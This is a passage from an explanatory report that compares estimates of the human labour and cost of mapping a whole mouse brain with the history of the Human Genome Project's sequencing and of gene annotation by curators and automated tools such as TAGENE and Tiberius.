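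False splits need a different approach. RoboEM steers along a fibre through the images, much as a self-driving car follows a road, and can continue where the segmentation broke off. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) cites an estimate by RoboEM's developers that the computing costs 400 times less than paying people for work of about the same accuracy. RoboEM also resolved false splits 3.5 times better than flood-filling networks, the kind of software used for the hemibrain. The 400-fold saving applies only to the tasks RoboEM can do, so it doesn't mean that a whole map would cost 400 times less.

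Google's PATHFINDER also joins fragments. It proposes several ways of assembling them and selects the one whose shape looks most like a real neuron. In a 2025 preprint, its developers reported that it made a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method on axons from a block of mouse cortex. They estimated that this could let proofreaders work up to 84 times faster than earlier projections for a whole mouse brain assumed.

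Further improvements are smaller but still save a great deal of labour at this scale. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which human experts couldn't tell from real ones. The retrained system made 4.4% fewer errors, mostly because it made fewer false merges. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If labour is proportional to the number of errors, the total must be

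157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

However, false merges may take longer than average to correct. Removing 4.4% of errors would then save more than 4.4% of the labour, and the implied total would be lower.

### Person-years for a whole brain

The simplest estimate for a whole mouse brain multiplies the number of neurons by the average for FlyWire:

70 million × 28.5 minutes ≈ 33 million hours ≈ 16,600 person-years

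Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity, gives a much higher figure of about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is nearly three hours per neuron. The same calculation for other rates gives a very wide range:

| Basis for the estimate | Human time per neuron | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's figure, reduced 84-fold | 2 minutes | 1,200 |
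| Implied by Januszewski and Rieger | 6 minutes | 3,600 |
| FlyWire's average | 28.5 minutes | 16,600 |
| Wellcome | nearly 3 hours | 100,000 |
| Extending axons in MICrONS | 7 to 100 hours | 230,000 to 3.5 million |

FlyWire's average is probably too low for manual correction of a mouse brain, because mouse neurons are generally larger and have longer axons. The MICrONS rates are probably too high, because they come from cortical neurons, while more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny granule cells. In the retina, a ganglion cell took about 20 times as long as a bipolar cell, so an estimate for the whole brain should ideally use a separate rate for each major type of neuron.

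The two lowest figures depend on PATHFINDER working as well across a whole brain as it did on a small block of cortex. The top row also depends on the 84-fold improvement being relative to Wellcome's estimate. That improvement would leave an average of two minutes of proofreading per neuron, about as long as a proofreader spent on a bipolar cell that needed no corrections. Some neurons would still need much longer, so keeping to that average would mean leaving many neurons unchecked.

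Long axons are the hardest to reconstruct. Even with ten times fewer errors, the reconstruction of the 18.9-millimetre axon would still contain about 17, and a single false split near the cell body could remove most of the axon's connections from the map. Large folds in the tissue slices were the main cause of reconstruction errors in MICrONS, and an axon that crosses the brain is more likely to pass through one.

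The estimates also depend on how complete the map has to be. FlyWire spent 28 minutes per neuron, and in the resulting map only about 42% of detected synapses have both ends assigned to neurons. A more complete mouse map would cost more, and one meant only to show the main routes between regions might cost much less.

### From labour to dollars

According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading would make up more than 95% of the combined cost. Dividing the proofreading cost by 100,000 person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. At those rates, 3,600 person-years would cost roughly $250 million to $760 million, and imaging would become a substantial part of the total cost.

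Scaling up the cost of MICrONS gives an even higher price. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so repeating the $100 million project for each cubic millimetre would cost $50 billion. This is a poor forecast, because the project also paid for recordings and for developing tools that later projects can reuse.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish larva projects. At that price, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading. But a zebrafish larva is tiny, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that proofreading remains a particular bottleneck for mammals, whose neurons are large and complicated.

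A summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030 and marks $1 billion as a budget for a whole mouse brain. That budget allows about $14 per neuron, so the cost per neuron would have to fall to about a seventh of the zebrafish figure. The trend line is weak evidence that this will happen, because it joins projects on different animals, and part of the fall may reflect neurons that were easier to map or lower standards of completeness.

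Imaging costs are falling too. Collins and colleagues compare the type of microscope used for MICrONS, at about $250,000 each, with a newer design that costs twice as much but should work about ten times faster. They calculate that $100 million worth of the older microscopes would take 3.75 years to image a mouse brain, and $100 million worth of the newer ones about eight months. These times assume that laboratories can prepare slices fast enough and don't damage too many of them. Storage is cheap by comparison. Wellcome expected about 500 petabytes of images, which would cost around $5.5 million to store on hard disks at the 2023 price Collins and colleagues use.

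Another way to reduce proofreading is to make neurons easier to tell apart before imaging. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation, is developing a method called PRISM that gives neurons different combinations of protein tags, which act as barcodes. Software can join two fragments with the same barcode even when the fibre between them is too faint to follow. The method also expands the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine detail. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, report that the barcodes improved tracing accuracy in a pilot study of the mouse hippocampus.

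Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects to help deliver a whole mouse connectome in five years for $100 million. That is about a hundredth of Wellcome's estimate. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by a much larger factor, so such a drop is possible, but the forecast comes from the method's developer and relies on tools that were unfinished when it was made. A pilot study can't show whether the barcodes remain distinct and readable across 500 cubic millimetres.

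*The mind of a mouse*, an article from 2020, notes that an advisory committee for the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative had identified a whole mouse connectome as a transformative project. The initiative later held workshops on how to prepare and image whole mammalian brains. Wellcome recommended making the map a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, with early spending on technology to reduce the uncertainty about cost.

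None of these prices includes enough recordings to repeat the wiring-rule study across the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say the largest recordings in mice cover about a million cortical neurons, less than 2% of the neurons in the brain. Wellcome therefore recommended also mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain, after recording their activity or labelling their molecules.

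## The Human Genome Project: how sequencing became cheap

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, produced the first human reference genome, the assembled sequence that biologists now compare other people's DNA against. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that this first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. By 2022, it put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $525. Most of the fall came after the project had ended. The two prices are also for different work, since the later one depends on already having the reference genome. This qualifies an otherwise encouraging precedent for anyone hoping to map brains or neural networks cheaply.

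### Putting the fragments together

No machine can read a whole human chromosome in one go. The project's machines read about 500 letters of DNA at a time, using a method the biochemist Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. A chemical reaction copies a DNA fragment many times, stopping at different letters, and a coloured dye marks the last letter of each copy. When the machine sorts the copies by length, the colours appear in the same order as the letters. Biologists call the resulting string of letters a read.

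To sequence anything longer, they break many copies of it at random places, read the pieces, and have a computer join reads whose ends match. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a 2024 review, compares this assembly step to a jigsaw puzzle. Some stretches get more reads than others by chance, so each letter has to appear in several reads on average. This average is the coverage. If the reads land at random,

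share of letters missed ≈ e^(−coverage)

Onefold coverage leaves about 37% of the letters unread. Sixfold coverage leaves 0.25% unread, which is still about 7 million letters in a human genome.

Extra coverage doesn't solve the problem of repeats. More than half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur more than once, and a read that lies entirely inside a repeat could have come from any of the copies. Here are two invented genomes in which the sequence CAGT occurs three times:

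| | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Genome 1 | AA CAGT GG CAGT TT CAGT CC |
| Genome 2 | AA CAGT TT CAGT GG CAGT CC |

They differ only in the order of GG and TT. All the possible five-letter reads from either one are the same 16, so no program could tell which genome they came from, however many times the machine read each one. Six-letter reads can distinguish the two genomes because some of them contain a whole repeat plus one letter on each side. For example, ACAGTG occurs only in the first genome and ACAGTT only in the second. Real repeats can be thousands of letters long, far longer than the project's reads.

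### Clone by clone, or all at once

The public project dealt with repeats by dividing the genome before sequencing it. Its scientists put pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 letters, called clones once copied, into bacteria, which copied them. They cut every clone with an enzyme that recognises a particular short sequence and measured the fragments' lengths. Two clones that share many fragment lengths probably overlap, so the scientists could arrange the clones along the chromosomes before they knew the sequence.

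They then broke up each chosen clone, sequenced the pieces and assembled them separately. A repeat on another chromosome couldn't cause confusion, because the assembly didn't include reads from that chromosome. Each clone also came from only one of a donor's two sets of chromosomes, so differences between the two sets didn't look like reading errors. The work was also easy to divide among 20 centres in six countries. By June 2000 the centres were together reading more than 1,000 letters a second, day and night.

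*The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, calls the launch of Celera Genomics in May 1998 a bombshell. The company planned to skip the map, break up the whole genome at once and have a computer work out the order of the pieces, a method known as whole-genome shotgun sequencing. To get past repeats, Celera read both ends of longer fragments whose approximate length it knew. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) gives the lengths as 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters. If the two ends of a 10,000-letter fragment match two different unique stretches, the stretches must lie about 10,000 letters apart, even if nobody can read through the repeat between them.

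According to *The Celera paper* (2001), a news report in *Genome Biology*, Celera ran 300 machines that produced 175,000 reads a day. In nine months it collected 27 million reads, enough to cover the genome about five times.

Both groups published drafts in February 2001, but the result wasn't a clean test of the two methods because Celera also used the public project's data. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's paper, describes cutting that data into 550-letter segments and adding them to the company's own reads. The segments supplied 2.9-fold coverage, more than a third of the total. The public project's choice looks sensible for a first attempt, since its scientists expected the shotgun method to save work early but require more at the end to find and repair misplaced pieces. Most later projects nevertheless adopted shotgun assembly, and longer reads eventually removed much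 of the need for clones.

### An error rate for every letter

In 1998 the project was well behind the pace it needed. *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. I. Accuracy Assessment* (1998) argues that reaching three billion letters by the target date of 2005 would require better automation, and in particular less human involvement in processing the data. Phred, the program it describes, converts the machine's coloured peaks into letters. From the shape and spacing of the peaks, it also estimates the probability, p, that each letter is wrong, and reports this as a quality score:

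Q = −10 log10(p)

Every 10 points therefore means a tenfold lower chance of error.

| Quality score | Chance that the letter is wrong | Expected errors in a 500-letter read |
|---|---|---|
| Q10 | 1 in 10 | 50 |
| Q20 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Q30 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Q40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |

These scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about one in 1,000 of the letters scored Q30 is wrong. The companion paper, *Base-calling of automated sequencer traces using phred. II. Error probabilities* (1998), compared the predictions with actual errors and found that they matched across several kinds of chemistry and machine settings.

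With calibrated scores, software could make decisions that would otherwise have needed a person. Suppose two overlapping reads disagree about one letter. If both letters score Q40, the chance that either is a misreading is only about 1 in 5,000, so the reads may well come from two different copies of a repeat, and the program should hesitate to join them. If one of the letters scores Q10, a misreading is much more plausible. Agreement between reads is informative too. If two reads give the same letter at Q20, and their errors are independent and equally likely to produce any of the three wrong letters, the chance that both made the same mistake is

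0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 1 in 30,000

Phred gave each letter its own error rate, so the scores also let people leave the reliable stretches alone and work on the weak ones. Connectome proofreaders, by contrast, often have to inspect a neuron just to learn whether it contains a mistake.

However, phred's quality scores apply to individual letters, so they couldn't measure how often a computer had joined reads incorrectly. About 91% of the unfinished part of the public draft had an estimated error rate below 1 in 10,000 letters. Yet when the project's scientists compared draft clones with finished sequence, they found 8.6 possible assembly mistakes per million letters, about half of them small. Such mistakes are the genome's equivalent of false merges and false splits in a connectome.

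### Finishing by hand

The draft covered about 90% of the gene-rich part of the genome and had nearly 148,000 gaps. Turning it into a reliable reference was called finishing. Specialists looked at the gaps and low-scoring stretches in each clone and ordered experiments to resolve them, such as new reads starting from the known sequence at the edge of a gap. Where no clone covered a region, they searched other collections for one that did. NHGRI describes the work as very labour-intensive.

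By 2004 only 341 gaps remained, and the error rate was about 1 in 100,000 letters. An independent group had checked the error rate by collecting new data and reassembling a random sample of clones containing 34 million letters. Finishing the sequence made a large difference to anyone studying genes, because 58% of the gene transcripts (the working copies that cells make of genes) in the 2004 catalogue would have had at least one error in the draft.

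NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million, though the project's scientists wrote in 2004 that the two phases took roughly equal time and money. At a guessed $100,000 per person per year, $150 million would have paid for 1,500 person-years of work. The true figure must be lower, because the money also paid for machines and chemicals, but it was probably well above the 33 person-years spent proofreading FlyWire.

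The Human Genome Project sequenced about 99% of the gene-rich DNA it had targeted, but only about 93% of the whole genome. The rest was mostly highly repetitive DNA, including the centromeres, the regions that cells use to pull chromosomes apart when they divide. Many of the gaps elsewhere were next to long duplicated stretches, so more sequencing with the same methods would not have closed them.

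Progress on these gaps was slow. In *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence*, Cole, McCann and colleagues (2008) combined several methods to close eight of the 11 gaps in one of the smallest chromosomes, adding about a million letters, or about 0.03% of the genome.

### The price of the first genome and the second

The $3 billion usually quoted for the project was the original budget for the US contribution. NHGRI puts actual US spending at $2.7 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*, human sequencing was only a small fraction of this. The money also paid for new technology, ethics research and work on mice, flies, worms and yeast.

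NHGRI's range of $500 million to $1 billion covers only the human sequence. It includes the draft, the finishing, and the maps that showed where each clone belonged. The maps cost at least tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions.

In 2003, NHGRI estimated that a second reference genome made with the same technology would have cost about $50 million, a tenth to a twentieth of the cost of the first. By then the centres had working production lines and experienced staff. This saving from repetition is probably a better guide to what a second fly or mouse connectome might cost than the much larger fall in sequencing costs that followed once new machines arrived.

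### What drove the price down

NHGRI began collecting detailed costs from the sequencing centres it funded in 2001. It calculated the price of a genome from the cost of a million letters of raw sequence:

cost per genome = cost per million letters × 3,000 × coverage

The table uses the series in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, except for the last price per genome, which comes from DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

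| Date | Cost per million letters | Assumed coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | 6 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | 6 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $102 | 10 | $3.1 million |
| October 2008 | $3.81 | 30 | $342,500 |
| October 2011 | $0.09 | 30 | $7,700 |
| October 2015 | $0.014 | 30 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | 30 | $525 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by less than half, to $54 million, between September 2001 and March 2003, as the Human Genome Project was ending. The famous drop came after that, about 100,000-fold to date. These figures leave out any savings the project made in the 1990s.

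Sequencing costs fell unevenly. Moore's Law, the trend for computing power to double about every two years, is a common standard for rapid progress. From 2001 to October 2007, sequencing costs fell 13-fold, somewhat faster than the eightfold that Moore's Law would give. Over the next four years, they fell more than 900-fold because of one change of technology, which accounts for nearly all of sequencing's advantage over computing. From January 2012 to May 2022, they fell about 15-fold, which is slower than Moore's Law.

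That change was a new chemistry that could read millions of fragments in parallel. A Sanger machine sorts the copies of one fragment in each of its thin tubes. The new machines fix the fragments to a glass surface, add one letter to all of them at once, photograph the colours and repeat. NHGRI's centres began reporting costs from such machines in January 2008.

The reads were shorter, at 75 to 150 letters instead of 500 to 600. Each genome therefore needed more of them, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from 6-fold to 30-fold. In the year to October 2008, the cost of raw sequence fell 104-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only 21-fold because it required five times as much sequence.

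A second, smaller drop in cost came in 2015, with a system from the company Illumina that linked many machines. The chemistry hardly changed, but the cost per genome fell by two thirds between April and July.

Demand helped to pay for these improvements, because large studies of cancer and inherited disease needed thousands of genomes and companies competed to supply them. Wetterstrand and LoTempio also credit public money. NHGRI funded the large centres that bought and refined new machines, as well as a separate programme to develop technology for a $1,000 genome. Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person’s genetic code* (2022) puts Illumina's share of the world market at about 80% and reports the company's claim that new machines would bring the price down to $200. That price isn't directly comparable with NHGRI's $525, because companies differ in which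 costs they include. Connectomics has far fewer customers, so it can't count on the same commercial investment.

### Reading against a reference

The popular chart of these costs runs from $95 million down to $525, but the product being priced changed in 2008. NHGRI notes that its later figures are for re-sequencing, in which a computer compares a person's reads with the existing reference genome instead of assembling them from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio suggest that the "$1000 genome" is really a "$1000 alignment".

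Alignment is much easier than assembly. The computer finds where each read best matches the reference, then lists the letters that differ. A 100-letter read is usually long enough for this, though it is poorly suited to assembling a genome with long repeats. Short reads were useful for human genomes largely because the project had already built the reference with longer ones.

This method can miss rearrangements. Suppose that, of the two invented genomes, Genome 1 is the reference and Genome 2 is a patient's. Every five-letter read from the patient would match the reference perfectly, so the laboratory would report no differences, even though two parts of the patient's genome have swapped places. Real laboratories catch more by reading both ends of longer fragments, but they still have trouble with rearrangements among long repeats. They also can't place reads from regions that the reference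 lacks.

NHGRI's figures also leave out quality checks, alignment and interpretation of the results. They measure the cost of producing data. That cost fell much faster than researchers' ability to tell what a given difference in the data does improved.

### Closing the last gaps

*The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) presented an assembly without gaps, nearly two decades after the Human Genome Project ended. It has 3.055 billion letters and adds the 8% of the genome that earlier references had lacked or filled with placeholders, including all the centromeres and the short arms of five chromosomes. Nearly 200 million letters were new. They contain 1,956 predicted genes, only 99 of which seem to code for proteins. The assembly doesn't include a Y chromosome, because the sequenced cells had none.

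They succeeded mainly because two kinds of long read had become available. One kind was about 20,000 letters long with an error rate of 0.1% (Q30), accurate enough to distinguish repeats that differ by only a few letters. The other was more than 100,000 letters long, but over 5% of its letters were wrong (worse than Q13). The longer reads could span a whole repeat, like the six-letter reads in the invented example, and the more accurate reads could correct errors in the longer ones.

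The researchers used cells from a hydatidiform mole, an abnormal pregnancy in which the mother's DNA is usually lost and the father's is duplicated. The two sets of chromosomes were almost identical, so the researchers had to assemble only one genome instead of separating two.

The software represented the genome as a network of sequences and overlaps, with tangles wherever repeats allowed more than one route. Nurk and colleagues still had to resolve most of the tangles by hand, using the number of reads in each stretch to work out how many times the route should pass through it. They later corrected four large errors and 993 small ones in the draft assembly, and they estimate that the final version has about one error in 10 million letters.

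Even with the longest reads, the researchers could not fully reconstruct one kind of repeat. The genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins, sit in units of 45,000 letters that repeat many times on five chromosomes. On three of these chromosomes, the researchers could estimate the number of copies of each version but could not determine their order. They grouped matching copies together and warned users to treat these stretches as models. The assembly has no gaps, but about 0.3% of it may have problems, compared with 8% of the previous reference.

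A genome of this quality needs far more data than a $525 one. Nurk and colleagues used 30-fold coverage from the accurate long reads, 120-fold from the longest reads and 100-fold from short reads, plus several other kinds of data to check the large-scale order. The three sets of reads total more than eight times the coverage NHGRI assumes, and long reads cost more per letter.

Ordinary people's genomes are harder to assemble because their two sets of chromosomes differ. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Logsdon and colleagues used long reads to assemble both sets from 65 people. Only 39% of the chromosomes were complete from end to end. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a single cost curve for such genomes, because laboratories combine different machines depending on what they want to know.

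## Genome annotation: finding and labelling the genes

The Human Genome Project set out to read the letters of human DNA and to locate the genes, which were estimated to number 100,000 (Salzberg, *Open questions*, 2018). GENCODE, an international consortium, now lists 19,442 genes that code for proteins, and biologists still disagree about many of the entries. Doctors depend on this list because, after sequencing a sick patient's DNA, they usually first check which genes contain the unusual letters.

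### Signals in the sequence

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out stretches called introns and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. It then reads the joined exons in three-letter codons, each standing for one amino acid, a building block of the protein. In DNA letters, reading starts at ATG and stops at TAA, TAG or TGA. Introns nearly always begin with GT and end with AG, at boundaries called splice sites.

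Such short signals often occur by chance. GT appears about once every 16 letters in random DNA, and *Exogean*, a 2006 paper on a gene-finding program, puts exons at only 1% to 2% of a mammal's genome. Introns can also be thousands of letters long. As *RAGenome* (2026) points out, a program may therefore need information from a distant splice site to tell whether a letter belongs to an exon.

For more than 25 years, most gene-finding programs have used a hidden Markov model to combine the weak signals. The model assigns each letter to an unseen state, such as "exon", "intron" or "between genes". Each state has typical letter frequencies, and each move from one state to another has a set probability. The program looks for the series of states that best accounts for the letters.

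Suppose there are only two states. In exons 60% of the letters are G or C, elsewhere 40% are, and the chance of switching state at each letter is 1%. Every G or C then makes "exon" 1.5 times more likely relative to the alternative, and every A or T makes it 1.5 times less likely. But an exon needs two switches, one in and one out, which makes it less likely by a factor of

(0.99 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 9,800

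Because 1.5 to the power of 23 is about 11,200, the program marks an exon only where G and C outnumber A and T by at least 23. Real gene finders also use codon patterns and let an exon end only at a plausible splice site or stop codon.

These models find about 85% of individual human exons but get every exon right in only about 58% of genes, according to the 2019 paper *Double triage to identify poorly annotated genes in maize*. A single wrong exon boundary can garble the predicted protein.

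Deep learning has improved on this. *Tiberius*, a 2024 paper, describes a program that feeds the output of a neural network into a hidden Markov model. The program scored 62% on human genes, compared with 21% for the next best program that works from one genome's sequence alone. The score combines the share of real genes that a program predicts exactly right with the share of its predictions that are right. Tiberius takes less than two hours to process the human genome.

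### Evidence from RNA and other species

Biologists can also sequence the RNA that cells make and match it to the genome. Finished RNA has no introns, so introns show up as gaps in the match. But a gene leaves no RNA in tissues where it is inactive. Loveland (2024), in *Genome Sequence Annotation*, gives the example of FAM240B, a gene for a very small protein that seems to be active only in the fetal eye. Curators missed it the first time they went through the human and mouse genomes.

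A comparison between species eventually revealed FAM240B. Such comparisons are also a good way to recognise false genes, many of which look convincing in a single genome. An open reading frame is a run of codons that begins with ATG and continues to a stop codon. Protein-coding genes contain one, once the introns are out, but so does a lot of other DNA. Three of the 64 codons are stops, so the chance that 100 random codons in a row include no stop is

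(61 ÷ 64)^100 ≈ 0.8%

In random DNA the size of the human genome, ATG would occur about 94 million times across both strands. Roughly 770,000 of these would start a run of at least 100 codons without a stop. Real DNA isn't random, but this estimate suggests that an open reading frame alone is weak evidence of a gene.

Here is an invented one, much shorter than a real gene, with two possible versions of the same stretch in a related species:

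| | Sequence | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| Human | ATG GCA CTT GGA AAC TGA | Met-Ala-Leu-Gly-Asn, stop |
| Relative, version 1 | ATG GCC CTG GGT AAT TGA | Met-Ala-Leu-Gly-Asn, stop |
| Relative, version 2 | ATG GCA CTG GAA ACT GA… | Met-Ala-Leu-Glu-Thr, no stop yet |

Version 1 differs from the human sequence in four places but encodes the same protein. All four changes are in the third letter of a codon, which can often change without altering the amino acid. We would expect this pattern if mutations that damaged the protein had died out. Version 2 has lost only one letter, a T, but the loss shifts every later codon and removes the stop. If the relative is healthy without the protein, the human reading frame may well be an accident. PhyloCSF, the program that led curators to FAM240B, scores such patterns across many species.

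HEPN1 is a real example of a reading frame that probably isn't a gene. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, report that a shift like the one in version 2 breaks the HEPN1 reading frame in every species except the great apes. A large database of protein fragments contains none from HEPN1, and its eight most common human variants would all alter the protein. Three leading catalogues still list HEPN1 as coding. The mistake has also spread to many other mammals, where databases list HEPN1 as a gene using the wrong reading frame.

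### Curators and pipelines

GENCODE combines automated annotation with manual annotation by HAVANA, a team of expert curators. Software matches known RNA and proteins to the genome and predicts genes. Curators examine this evidence, read the relevant papers and decide what to record. *Mouse genomic and cellular annotations*, a 2022 review, describes a single database where curators approve, update or remove the software's entries.

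At first, the curators moved along each chromosome one gene at a time. This first pass through the human genome took about 13 years, according to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, a 2020 review. Loveland dates the end of the pass to 2013, and the mouse genome took from 2012 to 2018. She names 16 members of the team in 2024. If a team of that size had worked only on the human genome throughout, the first pass would have taken about 200 person-years. That is probably too high, because the curators also worked on other species, but even half that would be three times the proofreading labour for the FlyWire map of the fly brain.

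In a 2006 test on 1% of the genome, the best automated pipelines found most of the protein-coding genes that HAVANA's curators had found, but none fully reproduced the manual annotation. Loveland considers manual annotation more accurate, especially for families of similar genes, but slow and expensive.

Annotation projects save the most time when people only have to confirm clear cases. *Transcript Annotation in FANTOM3* describes a 2006 mouse project in which annotation would have taken 15,000 hours, or 7.5 person-years, at ten minutes per transcript (one RNA version of a gene). The organisers had software suggest an answer that a curator could accept by ticking boxes. Clear cases then took 10 to 20 seconds each, which was at least 30 times faster.

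A gene catalogue still needs revision after the first pass is finished. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consortium changed more than 37,000 existing human and mouse entries in two years, affecting nearly a quarter of the genes and pseudogenes (disabled copies of genes).

### Long reads and machine learning

Older RNA sequencing produced short fragments, and software had to infer which fragments came from the same molecule. Newer machines can read a whole RNA molecule at once. Kaur, Perteghella and colleagues (2024), in *GENCODE*, used these machines to look for long non-coding RNAs, molecules that cells make from DNA but don't translate into known proteins. They found about a million candidate transcripts in humans and mice, far too many for curators to examine individually.

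They therefore built an automated workflow called TAGENE, which curators tested repeatedly and supervised at key steps. They set it to reject doubtful candidates even if that meant losing good ones. For example, it discarded any transcript with an intron supported by fewer than 50 short reads, although Kaur and colleagues estimate that about half of the transcripts rejected for this reason alone were correct. The project still added 17,931 human genes and 140,268 transcripts, most of them in a single release.

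| Human genes in GENCODE | April 2022 | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding | 19,370 | 19,433 | 19,442 |
| Long non-coding RNA | 19,095 | 35,934 | 35,885 |
| Small non-coding RNA | 7,566 | 7,565 | 7,608 |
| Pseudogenes | 14,737 | 14,703 | 14,702 |

Long reads have hardly changed the number of protein-coding genes, but they have revealed many more versions, or transcripts, of each. *Ensembl 2026* (Yates, Austine-Orimoloye and colleagues, 2025) describes the addition of about 121,000 protein-coding transcripts through TAGENE. One gene, MAPK10, already had 192 transcripts in 2024. Nobody knows what most of these transcripts do, if anything, so GENCODE also publishes a reduced set averaging two per protein-coding gene.

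Machine learning has changed gene annotation more for other species than for humans. Mudge and colleagues describe GENCODE's first use of deep learning, to help locate the points where cells begin copying DNA into RNA. By late 2025, Ensembl, which publishes annotations for thousands of species, had made Tiberius and a similar program, Helixer, its default for genomes that lack RNA data. It released 1,927 genomes in a year, far more than curators could annotate by hand. *Accurate ab initio gene prediction in eukaryotes with Tiberius in multiple clades* (Gabriel, Brůna and colleagues, 2026) extends Tiberius to more groups of species.

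Software can usually copy annotations from the reference to additional human genomes. Ensembl has done this for 464 assembled sets of chromosomes from 232 people. Mudge and colleagues find that copying generally works, except where people have different numbers of copies of a gene or where the reference lacks the sequence. In one case the reference itself was misleading. Its copies of a gene called WASHC1 may all be pseudogenes, while the first gap-free human genome, assembled later, contains what seems to be the working version.

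### From 100,000 genes to fewer than 20,000

*CHESS*, a 2018 paper on a rival catalogue, traces how the estimated number of human protein-coding genes fell:

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1990s | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 2001, public project | 31,000 |
| 2001, Celera | 26,588, plus about 12,000 with weak evidence |
| 2004 | 24,000 |
| 2007 | 20,500 |
| 2014 | 19,000 |

Most of the estimates from the 1990s relied on short pieces of RNA, and pieces from different parts of one gene can easily look like several genes. Later catalogues included computer predictions that curators gradually removed when experiments and comparisons with other species failed to support them. The count mostly fell, but *Last rolls of the yoyo*, a 2017 paper, notes a rise to 22,333 in 2010.

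The number of protein-coding genes has recently risen slightly again, partly because curators used to ignore most reading frames shorter than 100 codons. Loveland reports 144 new protein-coding genes found by comparing species, 50 of which encode proteins shorter than 100 amino acids.

There is no comparable agreement about non-coding genes. *Metamorphosis and lncRNAs*, a 2026 review, cites a database with more than 95,000 human long non-coding RNAs, well over twice as many as GENCODE lists. RNAcentral (2025) counts 103,814 human non-coding genes of all sizes, compared with about 43,500 in GENCODE. Part of the gap comes from different standards of evidence, since GENCODE doesn't build long non-coding transcripts from short reads. Biologists also disagree about how many of these RNAs do anything useful, as part of a wider dispute about how much of the genome is functional.

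### Why the catalogues still disagree

Maquedano and colleagues compared GENCODE with two other major catalogues, RefSeq and UniProtKB. Together the three list 21,871 protein-coding genes. They agree on 19,268 and disagree on 2,603, or 12%.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Of the disputed genes, 669 are transcripts that run from one gene into its neighbour, and another 429 are segments that immune cells join to make antibodies and similar proteins. Without these two groups, about 1,500 remain, a third fewer than in 2018.

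The rest are harder to settle, because nobody can prove that a reading frame never produces a useful protein, so curators have to judge what is most likely. Mudge and colleagues give the example of URAD, whose protein helps other mammals break down uric acid. Humans lack that process, and there is no evidence that they make the protein. But the reading frame is intact and cells copy it into RNA, so GENCODE still counts URAD as coding in case it has some unknown role. Biologists had long considered another gene, MYH16, to be a muscle gene that no longer worked in humans, and its loss may have helped give us smaller jaws. GENCODE now lists it as coding because researchers have found 36 fragments of a shortened version of its protein, though nobody knows what this version does.

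New kinds of evidence can add to the uncertainty. One method captures RNA while a cell is translating it. GENCODE and its partners used such data to catalogue 7,264 translated reading frames outside the known genes, but accepted only ten as new protein-coding genes. Translation alone doesn't show that the resulting chain of amino acids has a function.

Maquedano and colleagues think the catalogues still list too many coding genes, and that as many as 3,000 may not code for proteins. They compared variants that change a protein with silent variants, which don't. Harmful changes rarely become common, so in a working coding gene the ratio of protein-changing to silent variants should be lower among common variants than among rare ones. For genes with direct protein evidence, the ratio falls from 1.96 among rare variants to 0.9 among common ones. For the 681 RefSeq genes that at least one other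 catalogue doesn't list as coding, it falls only from 2.31 to 2.24.

This is good evidence that most of the disputed genes don't make important proteins, but it is an average, so it can't show whether any particular gene does. The group's earlier lists of doubtful genes have held up fairly well. GENCODE has withdrawn or reclassified 908 of the 2,001 genes on the 2014 list. Maquedano and colleagues also suggest that false genes last so long partly because researchers gain more from discovering a gene than from showing that one isn't real.

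### Copying labels from one gene to another

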